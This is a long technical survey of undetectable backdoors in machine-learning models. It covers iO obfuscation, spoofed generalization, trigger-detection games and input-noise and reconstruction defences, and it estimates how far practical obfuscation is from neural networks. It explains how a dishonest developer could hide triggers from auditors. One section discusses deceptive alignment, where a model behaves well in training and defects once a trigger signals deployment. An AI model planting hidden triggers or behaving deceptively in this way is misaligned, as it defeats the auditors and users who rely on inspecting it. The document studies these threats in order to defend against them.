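The proof concerns the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 examples according to this rule, and training on them installs the backdoor. The training procedure has then learned the rule from those examples, so a defender who also has 10,000 labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognizes triggers just as reliably. An attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

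Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving the attacker and the defender the same budget. In one experiment, the secret was a single position in the input, and the attacker's and defender's success rose together. In another, learning the rule required solving *learning with rounding*, a close relative of LWE. The attacker failed to install the backdoor and the defender failed to reconstruct it, with both staying at chance level.

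This doesn't contradict the theorem about obfuscated models. Kaneko excludes attackers who write the rule directly into the weights, as the dishonest firm effectively does. The result is also about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. And the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, which an auditor with only the weights doesn't have.

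### Models that fit only their training data

Obfuscation can also hide a much larger defect than a backdoor. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021), in *Spoofing Generalization*, ask whether an auditor can tell a model that has learned a task from one that is right only on its training data. In one example, a drug company publishes the data from a large study with a model that recommends drug A or drug B. The model fits the data perfectly, but another study would be too expensive, so nobody can test the model on new patients.

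They say that a training algorithm *strongly spoofs* a task if it produces a model with these properties:

- The model is right on all of the training data.
- With probability 1/2, it is also right on all new data.
- With probability 1/2, it is right on exactly half of the new data.
- Given the training data and the model's code, no efficient test can determine which of these two cases holds with accuracy above 2/3.

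Moitra and colleagues prove that strong spoofing is possible if iO exists and there is a *unique* signature scheme, in which every message has exactly one valid signature. They construct a task in which valid inputs contain signatures. The auditor can check whether an input is valid but can't produce new valid inputs, so the only valid inputs the auditor has are the training examples.

To see why the auditor can't learn how the model treats other inputs, suppose a tool could determine from the obfuscated code whether the model answers yes or no on inputs that contain a certain unknown signature. Someone with the verification key but not the signing key could write a program that checks whether its input contains this signature and, if so, answers yes when the signature's first bit is 1 and no when it is 0.

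Because there is only one valid signature, its first bit is fixed. The program therefore computes the same function as either a program that always answers yes on these inputs or one that always answers no. After obfuscation, the tool must treat the program like the one it matches, so the tool's answer reveals the bit. Repeating this for every bit would produce a forged signature.

Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result without any unproven assumption. If the auditor's computing time is limited to some fixed polynomial, a firm with a larger polynomial time limit can produce a model whose accuracy on new data is close to either 1 or 1/2. For infinitely many input lengths, the auditor can't reliably tell which.

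These results also limit what researchers can infer from a network's weights. To explain why large networks perform well on new data, many papers bound the error with a formula, such as the product of the norms of the weight matrices. If strong spoofing is possible, no efficiently computable formula can separate good models from bad ones in every case.

The definition requires a spoofed model to have an accuracy of 1/2 outside its training data, the same as tossing a coin. Goldwasser et al. and Kalavasis et al. both overstate this by describing the models as wrong on everything outside the training data. A yes-or-no model that was always wrong would be useful, because its users could reverse every answer.

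Spoofing works only if the auditor can't get new data. A model that is right half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 new loan applications all right, so a bank could expose it by testing it on 20 whose correct answers the bank knows. The same test wouldn't expose a backdoor, because a backdoored model is as accurate on new applications as one without a backdoor.

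## Could the backdoor be caught while the model runs, or removed without being found?

A bank can sometimes protect itself from a backdoor that no inspection of the weights would reveal. The theorem on obfuscated models concerns an auditor who examines a model before anyone uses it. Once the model is running, the bank can check each application as it arrives and set aside any that looks like a trigger. It can also change how it runs the model so that any triggers stop working, without first finding out whether there is a backdoor. Both approaches have versions that provably work for simple enough tasks. For arbitrary programs, iO rules out any efficient way of recognizing triggers.

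### A game about one suspicious input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe the recognition of triggers as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a fixed class of yes-or-no functions, such as all decision trees with up to 1,000 leaves, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
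2. Chance draws the trigger x* from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but the chance that it disagrees with f on a random input may be at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full code, can draw more random inputs, and must either accept or reject.

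The defender wins by accepting the clean pair, by rejecting the backdoored one, or if the attacker's choice of f* broke the rules. A class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

The trigger has to be random, or the attacker could make the two cases identical. For example, if every model in the class approves exactly one application and the attacker knew x* in advance, they could let f approve only x* and f* approve only some other random application. In both cases the defender would receive a model that approves one random application, together with an unrelated application that it almost certainly rejects. The attacker would have removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f*. To prevent this, the attacker must commit to f before the trigger is drawn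 at random. The dishonest firm in the bank example faces no such restriction, so a defence that works in the game may still fail against it.

### What a defender with unlimited time can do

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the class's *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that approve everyone whose income is at least some threshold has VC dimension 1. The threshold can be set to approve or reject any single applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer one.

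If the VC dimension is d, the best confidence a defender can guarantee lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, but is never below 1/2. It approaches 1 only if ε becomes small compared with 1/d. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. With the same d, if ε is 1/999 or more, the attacker can ensure that the defender does no better than guessing.

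To achieve the lower figure, the defender relearns the function from its own answers. With the same numbers, they label about 200,000 random inputs with the function they received, then use only these labels to predict the answer for the suspicious input. They repeat this a few thousand times with new samples and take a majority vote. If the majority disagrees with the received function's answer, they reject.

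This works because f and f* rarely disagree. At least four out of five samples contain no input on which they disagree, so the labels in those samples match f's, and those samples usually lead to the answer f would have given. Larger samples would improve each prediction, but more of them would contain a wrong label.

The attacker's best strategy uses d inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The attacker labels these inputs at random and later flips the label of one of them, the trigger. The labels are still random after the flip, so the change can't be detected from them.

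Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that requires no relearning. The defender picks a random function from the class, strongly favoring functions that mostly agree with the one the defender received, and compares the two functions' outputs on the suspicious input. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the researchers consider this method more promising in practice because a defender might approximate it by making small random changes to a model's weights.

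### Defences that run quickly

The relearning method above takes exponential time because its optimal prediction procedure is very slow. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence, provided ε is below one over some polynomial in the input length and 1/δ.

Every efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. A class is *efficiently learnable* if a polynomial-time algorithm, given random labelled examples of any function in the class, under any distribution of inputs, very probably returns a rule that is almost always right. The defender uses this algorithm in place of the slow procedure.

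This defence uses only the model's answers, so obfuscating the code doesn't stop it. The proof requires only that the original function be learnable, and the backdoored version can be arbitrarily complicated. A bank whose loan rule is simple enough to learn could therefore use the defence on an obfuscated model. But the guarantee covers only random triggers, and a firm that chooses its own triggers might find inputs on which the relearned rule is wrong.

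Defending some classes takes much less computation than learning them. A *decision tree* checks one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to run the tree once on the suspicious input and count how many different bits it checks. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a 1% chance of error, the defender rejects the input if the count is 17 or more, because a leaf that deep receives fewer than one in 100,000 inputs.

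False alarms are rare, because even 1,000 such leaves would together receive less than 1% of inputs. A trigger x*, however, very probably lands on a deep leaf of f*. Consider all inputs that share a leaf with x* in both f and f*. The two trees disagree on every one of these inputs, so they make up at most ε of the total, and the theorem here requires ε to be below one in 10 billion. Their share is also at least the product of the two leaves' shares. The leaf that x* reaches in f very probably receives more than one in 100,000 inputs. If it does, the leaf that x* reaches in f* must receive fewer than one in 100,000, so the defender rejects x*.

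As far as Christiano and colleagues know, nobody has determined whether such trees are efficiently learnable from uniformly random examples. They call the depth check a *mechanistic* defence, because it looks at how the function computes its answer. They would like to find more of these, but it isn't easy. For logical formulas, one might look for gates that receive unusual combinations of bits. Take the formula "x₃ and x₄", and add a backdoor that opens on 1110:

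(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄)

In a version with 100 bits, the long AND outputs 1 on only one in 2⁹⁹ random inputs, which would reveal the trigger. Thomas Read found a way to rearrange the formula so that it computes the same thing but every gate receives each combination of bits at least one time in eight. The rearrangement uses only ordinary algebra, so an attacker wouldn't need cryptography to defeat this check.

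No one yet knows whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows with the logarithm of their size, are efficiently defendable. They are not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard.

### Holding the trigger and still failing to recognize it

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and iO exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. Their attack changes the circuit's output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always catch it, but no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

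The attack uses a puncturable pseudorandom function with a secret key K and a one-bit output. The attacker obfuscates this function to get f. After x* is drawn at random, the attacker punctures K at x* and builds a new circuit containing the punctured key and the opposite of the correct bit for x*. The attacker then obfuscates this circuit to get f*. In the three-bit example from the second section, with x* = 101, the new circuit would contain the seeds 0, 11 and 100, which give the right answers for the other seven inputs, and the wrong answer for 101.

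The proof goes from the clean case to the backdoored one in three steps:

| What the defender receives | How the circuit answers on x* | What hides the change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| f and a random input | Computes the bit from K | (clean case) |
| f and x* | Computes the bit from K | x* is also a random input, drawn independently of f |
| An intermediate circuit and x* | Looks up the correct bit | iO, because the circuit computes the same function as f |
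| f* and x* | Looks up the opposite bit | The punctured key, which reveals nothing useful about the correct bit |

Anyone who noticed the last change could use the punctured key to guess the function's value at x*, which puncturing is supposed to prevent. Someone with the full key K could easily notice the change by computing the correct bit and comparing it with the answer from f*.

The theorem on inspecting weights also assumes one-way functions and iO, and neither proof needs sub-exponential security. The defender in the game has the trigger itself, so they have more information than the auditor.

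Kalavasis and colleagues can add a backdoor to any trained model that the firm then obfuscates, but the result on triggers covers fewer models. In the game, the attacker also chooses the original function, and the attack works only if that function's answers look random, which would make the model useless to a bank. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method can protect every circuit, but it doesn't show that the triggers of an obfuscated loan model would go unrecognized.

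### Models that behave well only in training

Christiano and his co-authors did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, to study *deceptive alignment*. This is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a system to a backdoored function. The original function f corresponds to a model that cooperates everywhere, the backdoored function f* to one that cooperates only in training, and the trigger to an input with some clue that training is over.

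If the two models often disagreed during training, training would correct the bad behaviour. ARC therefore considers it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with 1/d, provided that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a neural network, d is similar to the number of parameters. Under this assumption, the theorem for unlimited computing time implies that a defence is possible in principle.

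ARC doubts that the relearning defence would work in practice, because a deceptive model differs from a backdoored one in two ways. Its bad behaviour comes from ordinary training rather than from an attacker, and its trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training, so it is not random. If the defender trained a new model, it might become deceptive for the same reason as the first. Methods that favour simpler or more "normal" functions might not help either, if deceptive strategies are more general.

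The result on obfuscated circuits also applies only loosely. ARC thinks training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated punctured function. But people already struggle to understand trained networks, so a trigger could still be hidden in a less formal sense. The defender may have an advantage because they can watch training, which ARC compares to having the attacker's key K.

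ARC suggests changing the game to make the analogy closer. One version would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it satisfies a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another would give the defender a record of the attacker's computation. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of a model that determines whether the model is in training, but they have few examples so far.

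### Adding noise to the input

The bank can also try to disable triggers without recognizing them. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that this is simple to do against their own backdoor, which reads the secret seed and the signature from the least significant bits of the input. Adding a little noise to the input destroys both.

Suppose a loan application contains five amounts of money, and a backdoored model approves any application whose cents are 37, 02, 91, 58 and 64, in that order. Before running the model, the bank adds a random number of cents, from 0 to 99, to each amount. An application with those cents then triggers the backdoor only if all five random numbers are zero, which has a 1 in 10 billion chance. The change will rarely affect honest applicants, because adding less than a dollar to each amount can change the decision only if the application was already very close to the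 approval threshold.

The firm can get around this if it knows what the bank will do. It could put the password in the hundreds and tens digits of the dollar amount and have its customers make the ones digit a 5. An income of $41,375.00 then has 37 in those two digits, and adding up to 99 cents doesn't change them. The bank could destroy this password by adding up to $99 to each amount instead, but that could change the decisions for more of the honest applicants, and the firm could then move the password to higher digits.

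Goldwasser and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2022 about a more careful version, which runs the model on randomly perturbed copies of the input and combines the answers. This version can neutralize a backdoor if the bank knows how far a trigger may differ from the original input and the model satisfies a smoothness condition. An attacker who knows the size or type of the noise can design triggers that survive it. In the extreme case, removing the backdoor would take so much noise that the model would be useless on clean inputs.

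Adding noise to an input also fails if the backdoor covers all similar inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) note in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on every input close to a chosen one. For example, the firm could make the model approve a favoured customer's application and all similar ones. The noisy copies would then get the same wrong answer, and the model's overall accuracy would barely change.

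For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest using a second model to correct typos in the prompt. Their example hides a message in spelling, with a word's standard spelling standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1, so correcting the typos would erase the message. An attacker could instead hide the message in the choice between synonyms. Kalavasis and colleagues say that modified attacks could bypass both of these fixes, though they don't construct any. They compare the situation to the history of backdoors in cryptography, where each defence leads to a new attack.

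Training the model further might also disable a backdoor, since even a few updates to the weights could disrupt the hidden mechanism. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoor can be built to survive gradient descent, the standard training method. They left open whether their white-box backdoor for networks built on random features can survive it too. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of that backdoor but reports no tests of further training or input noise.

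### Replacing the model's answers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on what triggers look like. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. When the bank needs the answer for a suspicious input, it queries the model on other random inputs and works out the answer from those. This works only if the true answers follow a simple pattern.

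Suppose a model returns the largest loan a customer can get, which should be three times their income, but the firm has made it return $500,000 for an income of $41,370. The bank draws two random incomes, say $20,000 and $70,000, for which the model returns $60,000 and $210,000. The straight line through these two points gives $124,110 at an income of $41,370, the correct answer. The bank repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, in case the model's answers for some of the random incomes are also corrupted.

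When each application has several inputs, the bank draws two random points that lie on a line with the suspicious one. Each point, on its own, must have the same distribution as an ordinary random application. Choosing points evenly along the line would violate this. Suppose the possible applications fill a ten-dimensional ball, with the suspicious one at its centre. Points chosen evenly along a radius would fall within half a radius of the centre 50% of the time. That region holds less than 0.1% of all applications, so an attacker could corrupt the model's answers throughout it without noticeably affecting the model's accuracy.

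The defence is secure if its output is essentially the same whichever accurate model the bank started with. The attacker then has almost no influence on the output, because they can only choose which accurate model to deliver. The bank can test the model's accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples, but it must assume that the true answers follow the required pattern. The defence must also use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the bank could train its own and ignore the delivered one.

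The table gives the four cases that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove. It omits constant factors in the second and third rows, and n is the number of inputs.

| The true answers are close to | How much the model's error can grow | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | 20n times | Queries to the model |
| A linear function, with only harmless noise in the true answers | n^0.9 times | Queries and labelled examples |
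| A polynomial of degree k | (nk²)^k times | Queries to the model |
| A yes-or-no function with no small Fourier weights | Slightly more than 4 times | Queries and labelled examples |

In the first three rows, the result is close to the clean answer for every input, including one chosen by the attacker, except with negligible probability. In the linear case, the number of queries doesn't depend on n, while the number of examples needed to learn the function from scratch grows at least in proportion to n. But a model with five inputs must be accurate to within $10 on almost all applications for the final answer to be within $1,000. The attacker can still choose where in this range the answer falls, though the version in the second row prevents them from pushing the average answer up or down.

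The requirement is much stricter for polynomials. With five inputs and degree 3, the error can grow by a factor of about 91,000 (45³), not counting the constant.

The last row concerns functions of bits. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which depends only on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. The theorem applies if every nonzero weight is at least some number τ in size. The bank uses an algorithm by Goldreich and Leonid Levin to find the parities with large weights by querying the model. It then discards the model and estimates the weights from its own labelled examples. The attacker can't affect the list of parities, because every sufficiently accurate model has the same large ones. The bank ends up with a complete new model that is statistically almost indistinguishable from one produced without the suspicious model.

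Decision trees of limited depth have this property. The delivered model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)². For a tree of depth 3, τ is 1/4, so the model may be wrong on at most about one in 2,300 inputs. For depth 10, the limit is one in 38 million. At depth log n, this method runs in polynomial time, but researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone.

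All four results use only the model's answers, so they also apply to obfuscated models. They don't contradict the theorem on obfuscated circuits, because a pseudorandom function has no simple pattern the bank could exploit. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the task but draw the trigger at random, while Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the trigger but not the task.

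These methods have to assume something about the task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the true answers have no structure at all, querying the model has essentially no advantage over collecting new labelled examples. Their positive results also assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed, which real loan applications are not. They describe their work as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually protect real models. A bank with a simple scoring formula comes closest to meeting the conditions, but it could probably train that model itself.

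## Could such a model be built today?

A developer can already run a language model on encrypted data, but doing so is slow and expensive. Researchers are still far from being able to obfuscate a language model with iO. The programs they have obfuscated so far take only a handful of input bits, and the implementations leave out protections that a secure obfuscator would need.

### What encrypted inference costs

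The whole-number scheme from the first section encrypts one bit at a time, which is far too slow for a neural network. Most systems for encrypted inference use CKKS, a lattice-based scheme named after its four inventors. It packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, so one homomorphic multiplication acts on all of them. CKKS can only add numbers, multiply them and move them between positions, so engineers replace functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, with polynomial approximations. Each approximation is accurate only within a limited range, and an input outside it can ruin the result.

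In 2024, a system called THOR ran BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, on 128 encrypted tokens in a little over ten minutes, using one graphics processor (GPU). The results were nearly as accurate as the unencrypted model's. In late 2025, Cerium, which spreads the work over several GPUs, cut the time for BERT-base to about nine seconds. It also ran Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in 134 seconds. If every token took that long, an answer of 200 tokens would take more than seven hours.

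Estimates of the slowdown from FHE commonly range from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, and these results fall within that range. Without encryption, a GPU needs roughly 5 milliseconds to run BERT-base on 128 tokens, so THOR is about 125,000 times slower and Cerium about 1,800 times slower, not counting Cerium's extra GPUs. Both ratios are rough, because a different GPU could make them several times larger or smaller. With bootstrapping, running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so deeper models don't become exponentially slower.

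Systems of this kind normally encrypt the user's input and leave the weights readable to the host. A developer who wants to hide the model has to encrypt the weights too, so each multiplication takes more computation and the model takes up much more memory. With typical settings, a ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes up about 16 megabytes. BERT-base would then need about 3,400 ciphertexts, or 55 gigabytes, compared with 0.2 gigabytes unencrypted. Llama 3 8B would need about 4 terabytes. The two-key construction doubles the memory needed because it encrypts the model twice. It also requires the customer to keep a record of every intermediate value.

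### The first obfuscators

Programmers started testing iO soon after Garg and colleagues published their construction in 2013. *Idea* (2015) benchmarked that construction and found it "far away from being practical". In *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (2017), Halevi and colleagues built a simplified version of a related obfuscator. To make it feasible, they dropped the random factors that force an evaluator to use each input bit consistently, so their obfuscator can handle only programs that read each bit once.

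A read-once program can check a password, but it is bad at arithmetic, including the multiplications that make up most of a neural network. It can't go back to an earlier bit, so its state must record everything about that bit that might still matter. The number of states it needs to compute the middle digit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the two numbers, whatever order it reads the bits in.

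The largest program obfuscated in this period was a pseudorandom function with a 64-bit key, 12 input bits and 62,000 gates. Obfuscating it took just under four hours, and each evaluation took about one hour. The obfuscator relied on multilinear maps, and cryptanalysts have since attacked several schemes built on them.

Publishing a table of all the answers is a much easier way to obfuscate a program with so few input bits. The table for a 12-bit function has only 4,096 entries. Two programs that compute the same function have the same table, so the table satisfies the definition of iO perfectly and requires no assumptions. Obfuscation only becomes useful when the table is too large to write down. For 64 input bits and a one-bit answer, the table would take up about 2.3 million terabytes.

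### Machina iO

Machina iO, a research team within the Ethereum Foundation's PSE group, is trying to build a practical obfuscator. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, from the Zero Knowledge podcast's newsletter, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the circuit has four one-bit inputs, a 16-row table could list all its outputs.

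*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) starts from *functional encryption*, in which a key is tied to a circuit C, and decrypting a ciphertext of x with that key reveals C(x) and nothing else about x. To turn this into obfuscation, the user also needs a way to get a ciphertext for any x they choose. Earlier methods produced these ciphertexts one input bit at a time, and had to run the encryption algorithm inside the decryption for each bit. *Diamond iO* replaces that step with matrix multiplication.

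For each input position, the developer publishes two matrices, one for 0 and one for 1, so a three-bit input needs six matrices. To encode 101, a user multiplies the starting vector by the first position's matrix for 1, the second's for 0 and the third's for 1. The resulting encoding is ready for decryption. With L input bits, 2L matrices are enough to produce all 2^L encodings.

The matrices also change the secret in each encoding. If two encodings contained the same secret, a user could subtract one from the other, cancel the parts that hide the secret, and recover it. Diamond iO multiplies the secret by a different random matrix for each choice of bit, so encodings of different inputs contain different secrets and this attack fails.

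The decryption that follows the matrix products takes far longer than the products themselves. Suegami and colleagues estimate that, with realistic parameters, the products take less than one part in 10³³ of the total evaluation time. Even if the products took a nanosecond, the full evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds on the same hardware, which is over two million times the age of the universe. Suegami and colleagues write that iO "remains far from practical".

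The code that the team could run in 2025 was much faster because it did much less. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, lists what it lacked:

- It encrypted only a key written into the program, not the whole circuit.
- It supported only linear operations in the FHE part of the computation.
- The team could not prove its original pseudorandom function secure.
- It left out the hash function that extends the scheme to ordinary programs. The underlying method hides only programs whose outputs look random, so the full scheme combines each answer with a hash of the input.
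- Its parameters might have been too optimistic for security.

The matrix products were the one part that the team had implemented exactly as in the theory.

Diamond iO's security proof rests on new assumptions too. One is evasive LWE, and other cryptographers have found attacks on it when it is applied to a related construction. Suegami describes two changes that would prevent these attacks. The proof also needs all-product LWE, a new assumption that the team tried and failed to derive from ordinary LWE.

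### Obfuscating only the last step

Like Garg and colleagues, the team wants to use FHE for the main computation and obfuscate only the program that checks and decrypts the result. In *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, Suegami and Bottazzi (2025) propose a single obfuscated program that could do this checking and decryption for any application. Several parties could create it together, and it would remain secure as long as one of them was honest. An AI developer could then release a new encrypted model without obfuscating anything new.

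Instead of the complete record that the two-key construction requires, the team would use a *succinct proof*, which is short however long the computation was. But even a short proof is a very large input for today's obfuscators. In *MachinaIO*, the project's proposal, Sora and Enrico put a lattice-based proof at more than 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, while their implementation supported only a few input bits.

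Succinct proofs also bring back the problem of false proofs, which the complete record avoids. The design would therefore need either a stronger kind of obfuscation or a proof system in which false proofs don't exist.

Another difficulty is that the security proof weakens with every additional input bit. Sora and Enrico write that, for L input bits, some parameters would have to grow on the order of 2^L to match the proof. They plan to ignore this until they develop a production-level application, since smaller parameters don't necessarily make an attack possible. That may be reasonable for a prototype, but its security wouldn't follow from the proof.

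In its 2026 project roadmap, *Machina iO*, PSE planned to obfuscate a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter, which it described as the "first practical iO beyond lookup-table scale". Work on checking succinct proofs inside an obfuscated program was due to start in the fourth quarter and continue into 2027. PSE lists the roadmap as 10% complete.

### How far away is a small neural network?

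A rough estimate can compare the 62,000-gate function, the largest obfuscated program described above, with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network takes an image of 28 × 28 pixels, has one hidden layer of 128 units and outputs a score for each of the ten digits. The weights, pixels and hidden values are eight bits each.

| Step | Calculation | Result | How certain is it? |
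|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | 784 × 128 + 128 × 10 | 101,632 | Exact for this network |
| Gates for each | 320 to multiply, 120 to add to a 24-bit total | 440 | Coarser weights could make this several times smaller |
| Gates in total | 101,632 × 440 | About 45 million | Leaves out ReLU, which adds little |
| Size compared with the record | 45 million ÷ 62,000 | About 720 times | Treats all gates as equally expensive |
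| Time to obfuscate | 720 × 4 hours | 120 days | Very uncertain, probably much too low |
| Time to read one digit | 720 × 1 hour | 30 days | Very uncertain, probably much too low |

The last two rows assume that time grows in proportion to the number of gates. In practice, each gate takes longer in a deeper circuit. Sora and Enrico cite a benchmark in which one component of their scheme evaluated a tree of 127 NAND gates in 643 milliseconds and a tree of 1,023 gates in 9,411 milliseconds. The second tree is only three layers deeper, but the time per gate rises from about 5 to 9 milliseconds.

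The estimate also ignores the number of input bits, which rises from 12 to 6,272. In Diamond iO, going from 4 input bits to 6,272 means publishing 1,568 times as many matrices, so a 50-gigabyte file would grow to 78 terabytes even if each matrix stayed the same size. But each matrix would also grow, because it needs rows and columns for every input bit. Once the input makes up most of what a matrix encodes, its number of entries grows with the square of the input length. If that applied all the way from 4 bits to 6,272, the file would take up about 190 million terabytes. The true figure depends on how much of the current file comes from the input bits, and on how much larger the numbers in the matrices must become.

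A language model is much further away. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion gates per token, at the same 440 gates per multiplication. That is 57 million times the record and would take about 6,500 years at one hour per 62,000 gates. Obfuscating only a program that checks a proof and decrypts the result would avoid most of this growth, because that program could stay the same size for any model. But it would not shrink the input for the digit network, because an 80,000-bit proof is longer than the image.

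*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also describes the iO-based backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues as far from practical. These estimates are for existing constructions, so they don't show that iO must stay this slow. A new construction could greatly reduce the computation required, as Diamond iO did for the step it replaced, by an estimated factor of at least 2¹¹⁸.

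### Why practical obfuscators don't inherit the theorems

Many obfuscators are fast enough to use today. They rename variables, reorder operations or add code that does nothing. For a neural network, a developer can shuffle the units or insert a random matrix between two layers and cancel it with its inverse. These methods are *heuristic*, meaning that they make a program harder to read, but nobody has proved how much harder.

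The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues doesn't cover models obfuscated with such a heuristic tool. A detector that flagged 30% of backdoored models and 5% of honest ones would break a cryptographic assumption if the firm had used iO. If the firm had used a heuristic tool, the detector would only show that the tool hides backdoors badly.

Part of the proof still holds if an auditor defeats the heuristic obfuscator. Even in readable code, no efficient test can distinguish a random string r from one generated from a seed, so the auditor can't tell whether the backdoor works. But they can distinguish the model from an honest one, because they can see the condition, which an honest model wouldn't contain.

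The 2022 signature backdoor also keeps its black-box guarantee after a tool scrambles the model's code, as long as the tool preserves the model's answer to every query. A dishonest firm could therefore combine the backdoor with such a tool today, and an auditor would have to make sense of the scrambled code to find it. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how difficult that would be. If several auditors failed, this would be evidence only about the methods they tried, and the bank could test the same weights again whenever someone invented a better method.

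An implementation of iO with reduced parameters is heuristic in the same sense. It may well be harder to break than a tool that shuffles units, but its users can't rely on the security proof.

### A backdoor that needs no obfuscation

Some backdoors are hard to detect even in a network that hasn't been scrambled. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes one for networks that meet three conditions. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The first layer must multiply them by a fixed random matrix that produces fewer numbers than there are inputs. The later layers can be trained freely, as long as small changes in their input cause only small changes in their output, and large changes in their input still show up in the output.

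The dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector z and generates the first matrix so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input then hardly changes the model's output. In the bank example, the firm could use this to make two very different applications get nearly the same score. Finding such a pair of inputs without z is provably infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The signature backdoor instead gives different answers to nearly identical applications.

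An auditor who can read every weight still has little chance of noticing. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the advantage of any test is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, that is 0.01. Unlike the guarantee from iO, this limit applies even to an auditor with unlimited computing time, but it is much weaker for realistic sizes, since 0.01 is far larger than the 2⁻⁹⁹ in the earlier example.

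The paper tests a basic implementation on small pictures of clothing. In the network's internal representation, the backdoored copy of an ankle boot image was much closer to the original than a random image of another boot was. The experiment is preliminary and the three conditions exclude many networks, but a firm could build this backdoor with ordinary hardware.

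## Would refusing obfuscated models solve the problem?

A bank can protect itself from the backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues by refusing every obfuscated model. Their theorem shows that nobody can efficiently tell an obfuscated model with a backdoor from an obfuscated model without one, and a bank that rejects both doesn't need to. But refusal also shuts out developers with honest reasons to hide how a model works, and some networks with ordinary-looking weights can contain hard-to-detect backdoors too. To rule those out, the bank has to check how the firm made the model.

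The bank can easily recognize a model that has gone through iO because it is much larger than an ordinary network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, points out that even the honest models in the theorem contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them less natural than the networks the paper studies.

Heuristic obfuscation tools make the rule harder to apply, because a lightly scrambled network can look much like a compressed one. Developers often compress networks by rounding their weights or removing units to make them run faster. The bank can avoid having to tell scrambled networks from compressed ones by asking for the network exactly as it was at the end of training.

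### What honest developers would lose

Kalavasis and colleagues give two reasons why an honest firm might obfuscate a model. One is to protect trade secrets. Companies that develop large language models often keep the weights of their best models secret and answer customers' queries on their own computers. With obfuscation, they could give customers the model to run themselves. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft Office, which Microsoft distributes as machine code without the source code.

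The other reason is to protect the training data, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct parts of it from a model's weights. Obfuscation gives only partial protection, because some attacks need only the model's answers. For example, attackers can often tell whether a person's record was in the training data by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Kalavasis and colleagues recommend *differential privacy* against such attacks. In its usual form, the developer adds noise during training so that no single record influences the model much.

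They also write that these defences stop working once an attacker has the weights. That is too pessimistic about differential privacy, whose standard guarantee limits what anyone can learn about a record, even from the weights. A firm worried only about its training data can therefore use differential privacy and deliver readable weights, usually with some loss of accuracy.

A firm with trade secrets has no such alternative. If the bank refuses obfuscated models, the firm may offer to answer queries instead of delivering the weights. The bank would then have only black-box access, under which the signature backdoor from 2022 is provably undetectable. Refusal therefore helps only if the firm agrees to hand over a readable model.

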